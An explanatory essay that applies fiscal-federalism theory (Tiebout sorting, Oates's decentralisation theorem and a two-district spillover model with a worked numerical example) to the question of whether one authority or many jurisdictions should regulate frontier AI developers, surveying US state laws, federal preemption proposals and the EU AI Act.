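# Fiscal federalism and AI regulation: one authority or many jurisdictions

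## Who makes rules for AI developers, and the terms of the debate

Fiscal federalism is the branch of economics that studies which level of government should do what, and how many governments there should be. Economists developed it to think about schools, roads and taxes. The same reasoning applies to whether one authority or many should oversee the companies that develop AI, a question now before legislatures in the United States and Europe. The debate mainly concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A jurisdiction is any territory whose government can make and enforce its own rules, such as a town, a US state, a country or the EU. Consolidation means putting oversight of frontier developers under one authority whose rules replace those of the jurisdictions below it.

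As of December 2026, no single authority regulates AI developers in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at frontier developers, Congress has enacted none, and the White House works through a voluntary accord with six companies. The EU has gone further towards a single authority, though mainly for one class of AI.

### Public goods, spillovers and preemption

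A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that is hard to deny to anyone. A local public good is a service or protection that everyone in one jurisdiction shares and that can differ between jurisdictions, as when one town lights its streets all night and the next switches the lights off at midnight. Safety regulation can be a local public good. If a state makes a developer fix a model that would have helped someone attack the state's water system, every resident is safer, including residents who never use AI and those who opposed the law.

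The same fix also protects water systems in the next state, which did nothing to produce it. Economists call this a spillover and measure it by κ, the share of the benefit from a jurisdiction's public good that goes to people outside it. In the simplest model, which has two districts, κ ranges from 0, when the whole benefit stays in the district that acted, to 1/2, when the neighbour gains as much as that district.

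Preemption occurs when a higher government's law cancels or bars lower governments' laws on the same matter. In the United States it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it where federal rules are so pervasive that they cover a whole field. Its breadth varies widely. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left states free to legislate on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots.

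A federal rule can leave states more or less room to set their own. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If that rule were only a floor, a central minimum that lower governments may exceed, California could still demand a report within 24 hours. If it were also a ceiling, a central rule that they may not exceed, 72 hours would be the standard everywhere. Congress could also set a ceiling with no floor, by forbidding the states to require reports and requiring none itself. The House of Representatives voted for roughly this arrangement in May 2025.

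### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

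New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After late amendments, it follows California's text closely, with the same revenue threshold and duty to publish a framework. It differs mostly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee compliance. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

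Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, instead dealt with AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required the makers and users of such AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legislators first postponed the act to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, SpaceX's AI company, sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start on 1 January 2027. The episode matters because the federal government put pressure on a state law without any act of Congress.

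### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025 the House proposed to bar states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law that singled out AI. Bullock recounts that supporters tried to save the proposal by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that apply to all technologies alike, and tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Bullock objected that the measure would have displaced a very broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing". Republican leaders tried again in November, through the annual defence bill, and failed again.

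In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump then directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from the states concerned, and criticised Colorado's act by name. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute, he could only use lawsuits and financial pressure, and ask Congress for a preemption law.

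By mid-2026 the terms of the bargain had changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption clause (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and its main aim did not include laws on how people use AI. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) concluded that the clause could still displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock called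 the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written because the preemption was so sweeping.

Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a narrower successor on 23 July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

| Who | Main duties in the July version |
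|---|---|
| Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; undergo a yearly independent audit |
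| Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

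In exchange, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers and users of AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and seek penalties under the federal act. Representative Scott Peters, in the sponsors' release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, welcomed uniform standards as the alternative to a fifty-state patchwork.

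Neither that bill nor any other AI bill got far. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Preemption was still part of the Senate's plans at that point. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws.

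The three main proposals of early December 2026 drop the override, leaving stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them: a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now backs without Obernolte's formal support; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

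FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE differ in how much they require of developers. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost at once.

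The SAFE sponsors explicitly leave room for state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, says Utah and other states could set safeguards of their own. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change since May 2025 is large, but because Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, it is better evidence of where Democrats stand than of where Congress does.

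The midterm elections of November 2026 strengthen that side. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and will have to be reintroduced. A bill that overrides state laws will need the consent of Democratic leaders. Because President Trump keeps the veto, a bill that leaves them in place will need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stay in force.

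### The White House's own demands

The administration has meanwhile begun making its own demands. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

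The six companies received their deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

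In practice, developers may face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But an accord cannot preempt state laws, so it adds national expectations on top of them. A developer that satisfies the task force in January will still have to publish the framework that California requires.

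### Europe's division of labour

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides supervision by type of AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers.

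In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that give the EU more supervisory power. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office will supervise the system too, with some exceptions. The amendments also delay the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

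The American debate often treats writing rules and enforcing them as one question, but the EU has separated them. Its AI Act establishes a single set of rules and largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions, so it is both a floor and a ceiling. The 27 member states enforce most of those rules.

No international body has authority over AI developers. Governments meet to discuss AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the focus of these meetings has shifted from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

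### What an economist's test adds

Lawyers usually argue about whether Congress may displace a state law and whether the state had the authority to pass it. Bullock offers a rule of thumb from that tradition, which is that the states' case is strongest on local matters of health and safety, and the federal case is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Frontier AI falls under both headings, because a developer sells one model across the country and a failure of that model can injure people in a particular town. Bullock would let Congress and the states settle the boundary over years, one narrow category at a time, as they did with electricity and aviation.

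Economists ask instead which arrangement would leave people better off. The answer depends partly on taste differences, meaning how much jurisdictions differ in the amount of safety regulation their residents want. Charles Tiebout argued that people can reveal these preferences by moving, and Wallace Oates weighed the value of fitting policy to local preferences against the benefits that cross borders. The rest of the answer depends on the size of those spillovers and on how much a country saves by doing a job once instead of fifty times.

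Calling state AI laws a "patchwork" is a claim about compliance costs, so the strength of the argument depends on the facts. Bullock judged in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. If state laws on frontier AI remain as similar as they are now, complying with a third will cost a developer little more than complying with the first two. But that similarity also weakens the case for having three laws, because nearly identical laws do little to serve people who want different things.

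The economist's test also applies to each regulatory task separately. Regulating AI includes writing standards, auditing companies, receiving incident reports and punishing violations, and the best level of government may differ from task to task. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divided these tasks, moving standard-setting to the federal government while leaving state attorneys general a role in enforcing the standards.

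## Tiebout's model: people choosing governments by moving

To fit a public good to local tastes, a government has to know those tastes, but people have a reason to hide them. Suppose a town plans to spray against mosquitoes and will tax each household according to what the spraying is worth to it. A household that says the spraying is worth nothing to it pays nothing and still gets fewer bites. In the 1950s the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that for this reason no market could set the right amount of a public good. That left the decision to politics, in which officials guess what a typical voter wants.

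Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this argument for national spending but argued that it need not hold for local spending. In 1954 American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, more than the $15 billion the federal government spent outside defence. Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, traces the idea to a graduate seminar that Musgrave taught in the early 1950s, where Tiebout proposed it jokingly. Neither Musgrave nor Samuelson was impressed by it, and few economists used it before 1969, when Wallace Oates connected it with house prices.

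### Moving as a purchase

In Tiebout's model, each town offers a fixed package of services at a fixed level of tax. People compare the packages and move to the town they like best, a process economists now call Tiebout sorting. A couple with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while a golfer may look for one with a municipal course. Nobody can have a town's package without living there and paying its taxes, so people gain nothing by pretending not to want it. Tiebout wrote that the decision to move or stay "replaces the usual market test of willingness to buy a good".

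People leave towns with unpopular packages for towns with popular ones, so town governments do not have to discover what anyone wants. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to their ideal package.

The model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People have settled tastes and can move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town charges and provides, and they act on the differences.
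3. They have a large number of towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm people in other towns, so the spillover κ is zero.
6. Every package has a best size of town, the number of residents at which the cost per resident is lowest.
7. Towns below their best size try to attract residents, towns above it try to shed them, and towns at the best size try to stay there.

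*Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2001) illustrates what sorting can achieve with a case in which a resident's loss is the square of the gap between the policy they get and the policy they want. Each town minimises its residents' total loss by choosing the average of their ideal policies. For example, suppose two towns have 100 people each. In Easton, 60 people want the town to spend $6,000 a head and 40 want $2,000. In Weston, the numbers are reversed. Easton therefore spends $4,400 a head and Weston $3,600.

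With spending measured in thousands of dollars, a big spender who lives in Weston has a loss of 2.4², or 5.76, compared with 1.6², or 2.56, in Easton. This person will move if the trouble of moving is less than the difference, 3.2. The move raises Easton's average and lowers Weston's, which gives the next big spender a stronger reason to follow. Once everyone has sorted, each town spends exactly what its residents want and the losses are zero.

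### The beach and the number of towns

Tiebout uses a beach to illustrate why a town has a best size. Suppose that, given its residents' tastes, a seaside town works best with 13,000 people, who need 500 yards of beach. If the town doubled to 26,000 people, it would need 1,000 yards, but the beach is only 600 yards long. The beach is a fixed factor, a resource that does not grow with the population. A fixed supply of land would also limit the town's size if zoning laws kept out apartment blocks.

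Without a fixed factor, the model doesn't determine the number of towns. In Tiebout's extreme version, services cost the same per person in a town of any size, and the number of possible towns is infinite. Everyone can then find a town that matches their tastes exactly, if necessary by living in it alone. The result is as efficient as a private market, but it amounts to making each person their own municipal government. In the opposite case, where the cost per resident keeps falling as a town grows, one town could absorb everyone. A fixed factor rules out both outcomes. If 130,000 people wanted the seaside package, they would fill ten towns of 13,000, if the coast had ten such beaches.

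If it has only nine, the last 13,000 people must take their second choice. How much they lose depends on how closely another town resembles the one they wanted. For this reason Tiebout claimed only that his model approximates the result of a market.

### What Tiebout conceded

Moving takes money and effort, and Tiebout treated this as what people must spend to register a demand. He imagined lifeguards across the country organising and winning higher wages. Taxes then rise in every beach town, and a resident who rarely swims must decide whether a lower tax bill elsewhere is worth the move. People are matched less well to packages when moving is harder. He argued that shoppers also pay to reach the shops, so the problem is not unique to governments. He also thought the argument was weaker for state governments than for towns.

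Tiebout conceded more on spillovers. A town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease protects its neighbour's trees, and a town with poor policing adds to crime in other towns. He accepted that some functions should move to a larger unit of government where such effects are large enough, and he cited the state police and the FBI. In a later paper, *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization* (1961), he considered a town that refuses to spray against mosquitoes while all its neighbours do. A higher government could make the town pay its neighbours for the benefit. In practice, he observed, higher governments tend to set minimum standards instead, and a town that wants more than the minimum can have it at its own expense. The draft SAFE AI Act likewise sets a minimum standard but no maximum.

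Under Tiebout's 1956 test, merging several towns is justified on economic grounds only if it provides more of some service for the same total cost and no less of any other. A metropolitan police force that saved money but left one suburb with fewer patrols would fail, because that suburb's residents had chosen their level of protection when they chose where to live. Supporters of a merger therefore bear the burden of proof, but only where residents really did choose.

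The 1961 paper also qualifies the idea that people simply choose among the packages of taxes and services that governments offer. Rich households can use zoning to keep poorer ones out and so avoid sharing the cost of services with them. Firms often bargain before they arrive, commonly for some years free of tax, so a large employer can change a package that a household has to accept as it is.

### Why free movement is not enough

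Sorting can fail even when moving is free. Suppose Easton and Weston each start with 50 big spenders and 50 small ones. Both towns spend $4,000 a head, so nobody gains by moving alone, although everyone would gain if 50 people from each town swapped places. Boadway and Tremblay (2010), in *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model*, draw on work by the economist Truman Bewley to conclude that no market coordinates where people choose to live, so nothing guarantees that people with similar tastes end up together. In some versions of the model, the population never settles because some household always wants to move again.

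Boadway and Tremblay also find a central gap in Tiebout's argument. He meant people's departures, rather than their votes and complaints, to reveal what they want. Yet his city managers set the package by following the wishes of older residents, and he never explains how they learn those wishes. The number of towns must also be free to change until each has its best size, whereas the number of states in a federation is fixed. Boadway and Tremblay's most practical objection is that households are far from fully mobile between states, so states compete mainly for capital and businesses. This last point matters more for AI than the theoretical gaps because, in the United States, states have written the frontier laws.

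Voting adds a further difficulty. When residents choose the level of services by majority vote, everyone in a town pays the same tax, and people move freely, the system can settle with people of different tastes mixed together in towns of the wrong size. Jan Brueckner showed this in 1979, and *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) summarises the result.

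Property taxes make matters worse. In a rich suburb of ten households, each might pay $10,000 a year towards the local school. If a poorer family moves into a small new house and pays $2,000, spending per household falls to about $9,270. The new family has good reason to move, because it receives more than four times what it pays, but each existing household now receives about $730 less than it pays.

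Calabrese, Epple and Romano's *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (2011) estimated how much this matters by simulating a metropolitan area with realistic incomes and housing. It compared many towns with a single government that provides the same services everywhere. If a planner charged every household in a town the same tax, efficient sorting would be worth 2.67% of average household income. When residents voted on property taxes instead, the whole gain disappeared and households were on average slightly worse off than under the single government. Placing households where the planner would have put them, while keeping the property tax and the voting, recovered 80% of the gain, so the main cause of the loss was poorer households crowding into richer towns. Dividing the area into as many as 100 towns did not help. Many towns did better than a single government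 when suburbs could add little housing, because rising house prices then discouraged the crowding.

In 1987, Suzanne Scotchmer and Myrna Wooders proposed an arrangement that works in theory, in which profit-seeking developers run whole communities. Everyone faces the same schedule of entry fees, which sets a price for each level of service. Developers decide what to build, residents decide what to buy, and the fees adjust until the two match. Competition drives profits to zero, and each community fills with people who want the same level of service. Earlier versions required developers to recognise each type of customer and charge accordingly, which the common schedule makes unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues call the model generally unrealistic but value it as a benchmark, much like the model of perfect competition. Governments seldom resemble these developers, since officials do not profit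 from offering the right package.

### Whether people sort in practice

If people choose towns partly for their schools and taxes, houses should cost more where schools are good and taxes are low. Oates found this in 1969, and later studies have confirmed it. Baicker, Clemens and Singhal say that estimates of the size of the effect vary widely, and they call the evidence for the model's main predictions mixed.

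There is good evidence that people move in response to local conditions, at least over short distances. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tracked population and toxic air emissions from 1990 to 2000 in 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, in urban California. Circles with polluting sites at the start lost 10 to 16% of their population relative to clean ones. New pollution was followed by a relative loss of 5 to 9%, and the end of pollution by a relative gain of 5 to 7%. These averages give a nearly empty circle the same weight as a crowded one. Weighted by population, the effects were about 3 to 5% for existing pollution and 3% for its end, and most estimates for new pollution were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the comparisons were between circles in the same school district or postal area. They show that people will move for cleaner air,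 but not that they choose between governments.

Eberts and Gronberg (1981), in *Jurisdictional homogeneity and the Tiebout hypothesis*, tested for the results of sorting instead. If people sort, a metropolitan area with more school districts should have less variety of income inside each one. They separated the variation within districts from the variation between them, and found less variation within districts where there were more of them. Hachadoorian (2016), in *Homogeneity tests of Tiebout sorting*, doubts that such tests can identify Tiebout's mechanism, because neighbouring places resemble each other anyway. Dividing any city into smaller districts will usually make each one more uniform, even if no resident chose where to live by comparing schools.

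Rhode and Strumpf devised a harder test. In their model, cheaper moving should make towns differ more over time, or at least not less. The costs of moving, including the cost of keeping in touch with home, did fall sharply. A three-minute call between New York and San Francisco cost $314 in 1915 (in 1998 dollars) and less than $1 by 1995. Yet American communities grew more alike. Rhode and Strumpf followed 92 municipalities around Boston, a sample of municipalities from 1870 to 1990, and nearly all US counties from 1850. Across counties, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of local education spending per head fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Counties' presidential votes also converged, as did most of the study's other indicators of taste. The main exception was racial separation between Boston and its suburbs, which they attribute to discrimination.

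Some of the convergence in spending may have little to do with where people live. Fischel points out that lawsuits have led states to take over and equalise much of the funding for schools. But most of the convergence came in the decades around 1900, before those lawsuits. Rhode and Strumpf also cite a national housing survey in which only 5% of recent movers gave public services as their main reason for moving, while about half named work, or family and friends. Fischel reasonably replies that someone who moves for a job can still compare local services with almost no extra effort before choosing a town. Together these findings suggest that services influence where people settle but are not the main factor.

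Bayer and McMillan (2011), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, reached a result closer to Tiebout's prediction. When they simulated a fall in the cost of commuting, households became markedly more segregated by race and education, and somewhat more by income. However, the change made it easier for households to live near people like themselves, and wanting to do so is a different motive from wanting a particular mix of taxes and services.

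Epple and Sieg (1998), in *Estimating Equilibrium Models of Local Jurisdictions*, tested whether incomes and house prices across towns fit the pattern expected if every household had already chosen its best option. Agrawal and colleagues report that they fit. Rhode and Strumpf object that this method assumes Tiebout's account of why people choose a town. Even a perfect fit would not prove his claim about efficiency. In a simulation by Calabrese and colleagues, which used a closely related model, households sorted by income but the gains from sorting vanished.

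### The assumptions as questions about AI

Tiebout wrote about households choosing suburbs. Applying his model to the oversight of AI developers requires deciding who the movers are and what they would be choosing. Each of his assumptions can then be checked against the facts.

| Tiebout's assumption | The question for AI |
|---|---|
| People move freely to the package they prefer | Who would move: developers, their customers, or the residents whom the rules protect? Would moving change the rules that apply to them? |
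| They know what each place offers | What is the package: a state's AI law alone, or also its taxes, courts and electricity? Can anyone tell how much safety the law provides? |
| There are many places to choose from | How many jurisdictions have AI rules that differ in substance? |
| Jobs tie nobody to a place | How strongly do skilled staff, investors and data centres tie a developer to its present home? |
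| Services have no effect across borders | What share of the benefit from one state's AI rules goes to people elsewhere? |
| Each package has a best size of community | How does the cost per resident of competent AI oversight change with the size of the jurisdiction? Is anything, such as the supply of expert evaluators, as fixed as the beach? |
| Places try to reach their best size | Do governments gain by attracting AI developers, and would they weaken their rules to do so? |

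## Oates's theorem: local fit against spillovers

Tiebout's argument depends on people moving to places that suit them. Wallace Oates made a case for local government that doesn't require anyone to move. Suppose two towns want different amounts of a public good, and a central government would give both the same amount. If neither town's choice affects the other, neither loses by deciding for itself, and at least one gains. Oates made this a theorem in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, then asked what changes when one town's choice affects the other.

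### The theorem and its conditions

According to the decentralisation theorem, local provision of a public good is always at least as efficient as any single level that a central government provides everywhere. It has four conditions:

1. The good benefits only the people of the jurisdiction that provides it, so κ is zero.
2. A given level costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it, so there are no savings from scale.
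3. Each local government provides the efficient level for its own residents, the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to all of them together.
4. The central government provides the same level everywhere. This is the uniformity assumption.

The theorem holds because a local government can always copy the central government's level of provision. If another level is more efficient for its residents, it chooses that one instead, and without spillovers nobody elsewhere is worse off.

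The third condition assumes that local governments already know people's tastes, which Tiebout wanted people's movements to reveal. This leaves Tiebout's problem unsolved, but it lets Oates's theorem apply to places that people rarely leave, so the theorem fits states and countries better than Tiebout's model does.

Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015) added household mobility to Oates's framework in *Oates' decentralization theorem with imperfect household mobility* and found that centralisation becomes more attractive as households become more mobile. Jurisdictions that compete for mobile households provide less of the public good. When a central government favours the majority's district, people in the neglected district can move there.

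Oates also described an ideal he called perfect correspondence, in which the jurisdiction that decides on each public good contains exactly the people who benefit from it. The residents of a street would decide on its lamps, those of a river valley on its flood defences, and those of a nation on its army. There would be no spillovers, but every good would need its own government. Kuhlmey and Hintermann (2016), in *Public Provision and Local Income Tax Competition*, say this would take an impracticable number of governments. Their example is a dam that protects the regions downriver as well as the region that builds it.

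As a rough practical guideline, Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, recommended assigning each responsibility to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs. He applied this to regulation as well as spending. A state's rules on AI in its own schools fit well at state level. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in a model sold worldwide, the matching jurisdiction is the whole world, and no government, including the US federal government, covers that area.

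### A model with two districts

Most goods fall between these cases, with some of the benefit staying at home and some crossing the border. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate published a simple model of this situation in 2003. It has two districts with equal populations, each providing one public good. Let the good be the strictness of AI safety rules, written g₁ in district 1 and g₂ in district 2. The utility of a person in district 1 is

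x + λ[(1 − κ) ln g₁ + κ ln g₂]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the person's income after paying for the rules.
- λ measures how much the person cares about AI safety rules. Its average is m₁ in district 1 and m₂ in district 2, so the gap between m₁ and m₂ measures taste differences.
- κ is the spillover, which enters here as the weight, from 0 to 1/2, that people place on the other district's rules.
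- ln is the natural logarithm. It makes each doubling of strictness worth the same amount, so further tightening brings less and less.

For a person in district 2, g₁ and g₂ trade places. One unit of strictness costs p per resident, and under local choice each district pays for its own rules.

A district that decides alone counts only its own residents' benefits. In district 1, a little more strictness is worth m₁(1 − κ)/g₁ per unit to the average resident and costs p. The district tightens its rules until the two are equal, which happens at

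g₁ = m₁(1 − κ)/p

District 2 likewise chooses m₂(1 − κ)/p. As κ rises, both districts choose weaker rules, because more of the benefit from each district's rule goes to residents of the other.

A central government that must set one level for both districts counts everyone's benefits. One more unit everywhere is worth (m₁ + m₂)/g and costs 2p, so the best uniform level is

g = (m₁ + m₂)/2p

This is what a district with average tastes would want if it stood alone. κ drops out because people face the same rules at home and next door, so how they weigh the two no longer matters.

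The ideal level for district 1 counts the benefits to both districts while still allowing their rules to differ:

g₁ = [m₁(1 − κ) + m₂κ]/p

The first term is the value of district 1's rules to its own people, and the second is their value to the people of district 2. The formula for district 2 swaps m₁ and m₂.

### A worked example

Let p = 1, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3, so people in district 2 care three times as much about AI safety rules as people in district 1. The best uniform level is then 2. Total surplus is the benefit to both districts minus the cost of the rules.

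| κ | Local levels (districts 1 and 2) | Ideal levels | Surplus, local choice | Surplus, uniform centre | Surplus, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 1.0 and 3.0 | −0.70 | −1.23 | −0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 2.7 | 1.2 and 2.8 | −0.95 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 2.4 | 1.4 and 2.6 | −1.24 | −1.23 | −1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 2.1 | 1.6 and 2.4 | −1.59 | −1.23 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 2.0 | −2.58 | −1.23 | −1.23 |

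The minus signs depend on the unit for strictness, which is arbitrary, so they do not mean that the rules do harm. Halving the unit would raise every surplus in the table by 2.77 and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Only those gaps have meaning, and they are in the same units as the cost of the rules.

With no spillovers, local choice is ahead of the uniform centre by 0.52, about 13% of the 4 units the two districts spend on rules. Under the uniform centre, district 1 gets rules twice as strict as it wants and loses 0.31, while district 2 gets weaker rules than it wants and loses 0.22. Local choice's lead shrinks as κ grows and disappears when κ is just below 0.20. At κ = 0.5, the centre is ahead by 1.35.

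Most of the damage from local choice comes from district 1. At κ = 0.2 it chooses 0.8 when the ideal is 1.4, because it ignores the effect on its neighbours, who care a great deal. District 2 falls short by only 0.2 because its neighbours care less.

For this reason, larger taste differences do not always strengthen the case for local choice. With average tastes fixed at 2, central regulation is better at any positive κ if the districts are identical. κ must exceed about 0.15 if their tastes are 1.5 and 2.5, and about 0.20 if they are 1 and 3. But with tastes of 0.1 and 3.9, the threshold falls to about 0.16, because District 1 then has almost no rules, which harms people in District 2. The exact figures depend on the logarithm, which penalises very weak rules heavily.

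A gain in total can also come with a loss for one district. At κ = 0.5, when the uniform centre replaces local choice, district 2 gains about 2.01 and district 1 loses about 0.66. In this example district 1 prefers local choice at every value of κ, because under local choice it benefits from its neighbour's stricter rules without helping to pay for them. Feidler and Staal (2008), in *Centralized and decentralized provision of public goods*, found a similar conflict between districts that differ in size. If a majority in each district must agree, the districts sometimes reject a central government that would raise total surplus, because the larger one expects to help pay for the smaller one's public good.

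In the American debate, the opposition comes instead mainly from states with stricter laws, because they have the most to lose from preemption. District 2 would resist the uniform level of 2 only if κ were below about 0.06. It has more reason to resist if it expects the centre to choose badly. At κ = 0.2, a central level below about 1.4 would leave both district 2's payoff and total surplus lower than under local choice. At κ = 0.5 the centre has far more room for error, since any level between about 0.8 and 4.1 beats local choice. The House's 2025 moratorium amounts to a central level near zero, which would not beat local choice at any value of κ.

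Tastes are hard to estimate from existing laws because the level a district chooses also depends on κ. A district that chooses a level of 0.8 may have a taste of 1 and a κ of 0.2, or a taste of 1.6 and a κ of 0.5. Most American states have no law on frontier AI. Their residents may not want one, or their legislators may expect California's law to protect residents anyway.

### Paying districts to count their neighbours

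A central government can correct a local decision without taking it over. Oates proposed matching grants, in which the centre pays a share of what a local government spends, with a larger share where spillovers are larger. In the example at κ = 0.2, district 1 would choose the ideal 1.4 if the centre paid 43% of its costs, and district 2 would choose 2.6 if the centre paid 8%. Total surplus would be −1.04, which is better than under local choice or a uniform central policy.

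To set those percentages, however, the centre has to know both districts' tastes and the size of the spillover, and if it knew those, it could set the right levels itself. Agrawal and colleagues add that some spillovers are so large that no finite matching rate would correct them, so the centre would have to provide the service. Grants also work less well for rules than for roads, because a state pays for the inspectors who enforce its AI law, but developers and their customers bear much of the cost of complying.

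### Why would a central government be uniform?

The last column of the table shows that a central planner who could set a different level for each district would match local choice at κ = 0 and beat it at every higher value. Oates's case for local choice therefore depends on some reason why real central governments cannot do this. Agrawal and colleagues call uniformity the key assumption behind almost all work on fiscal federalism.

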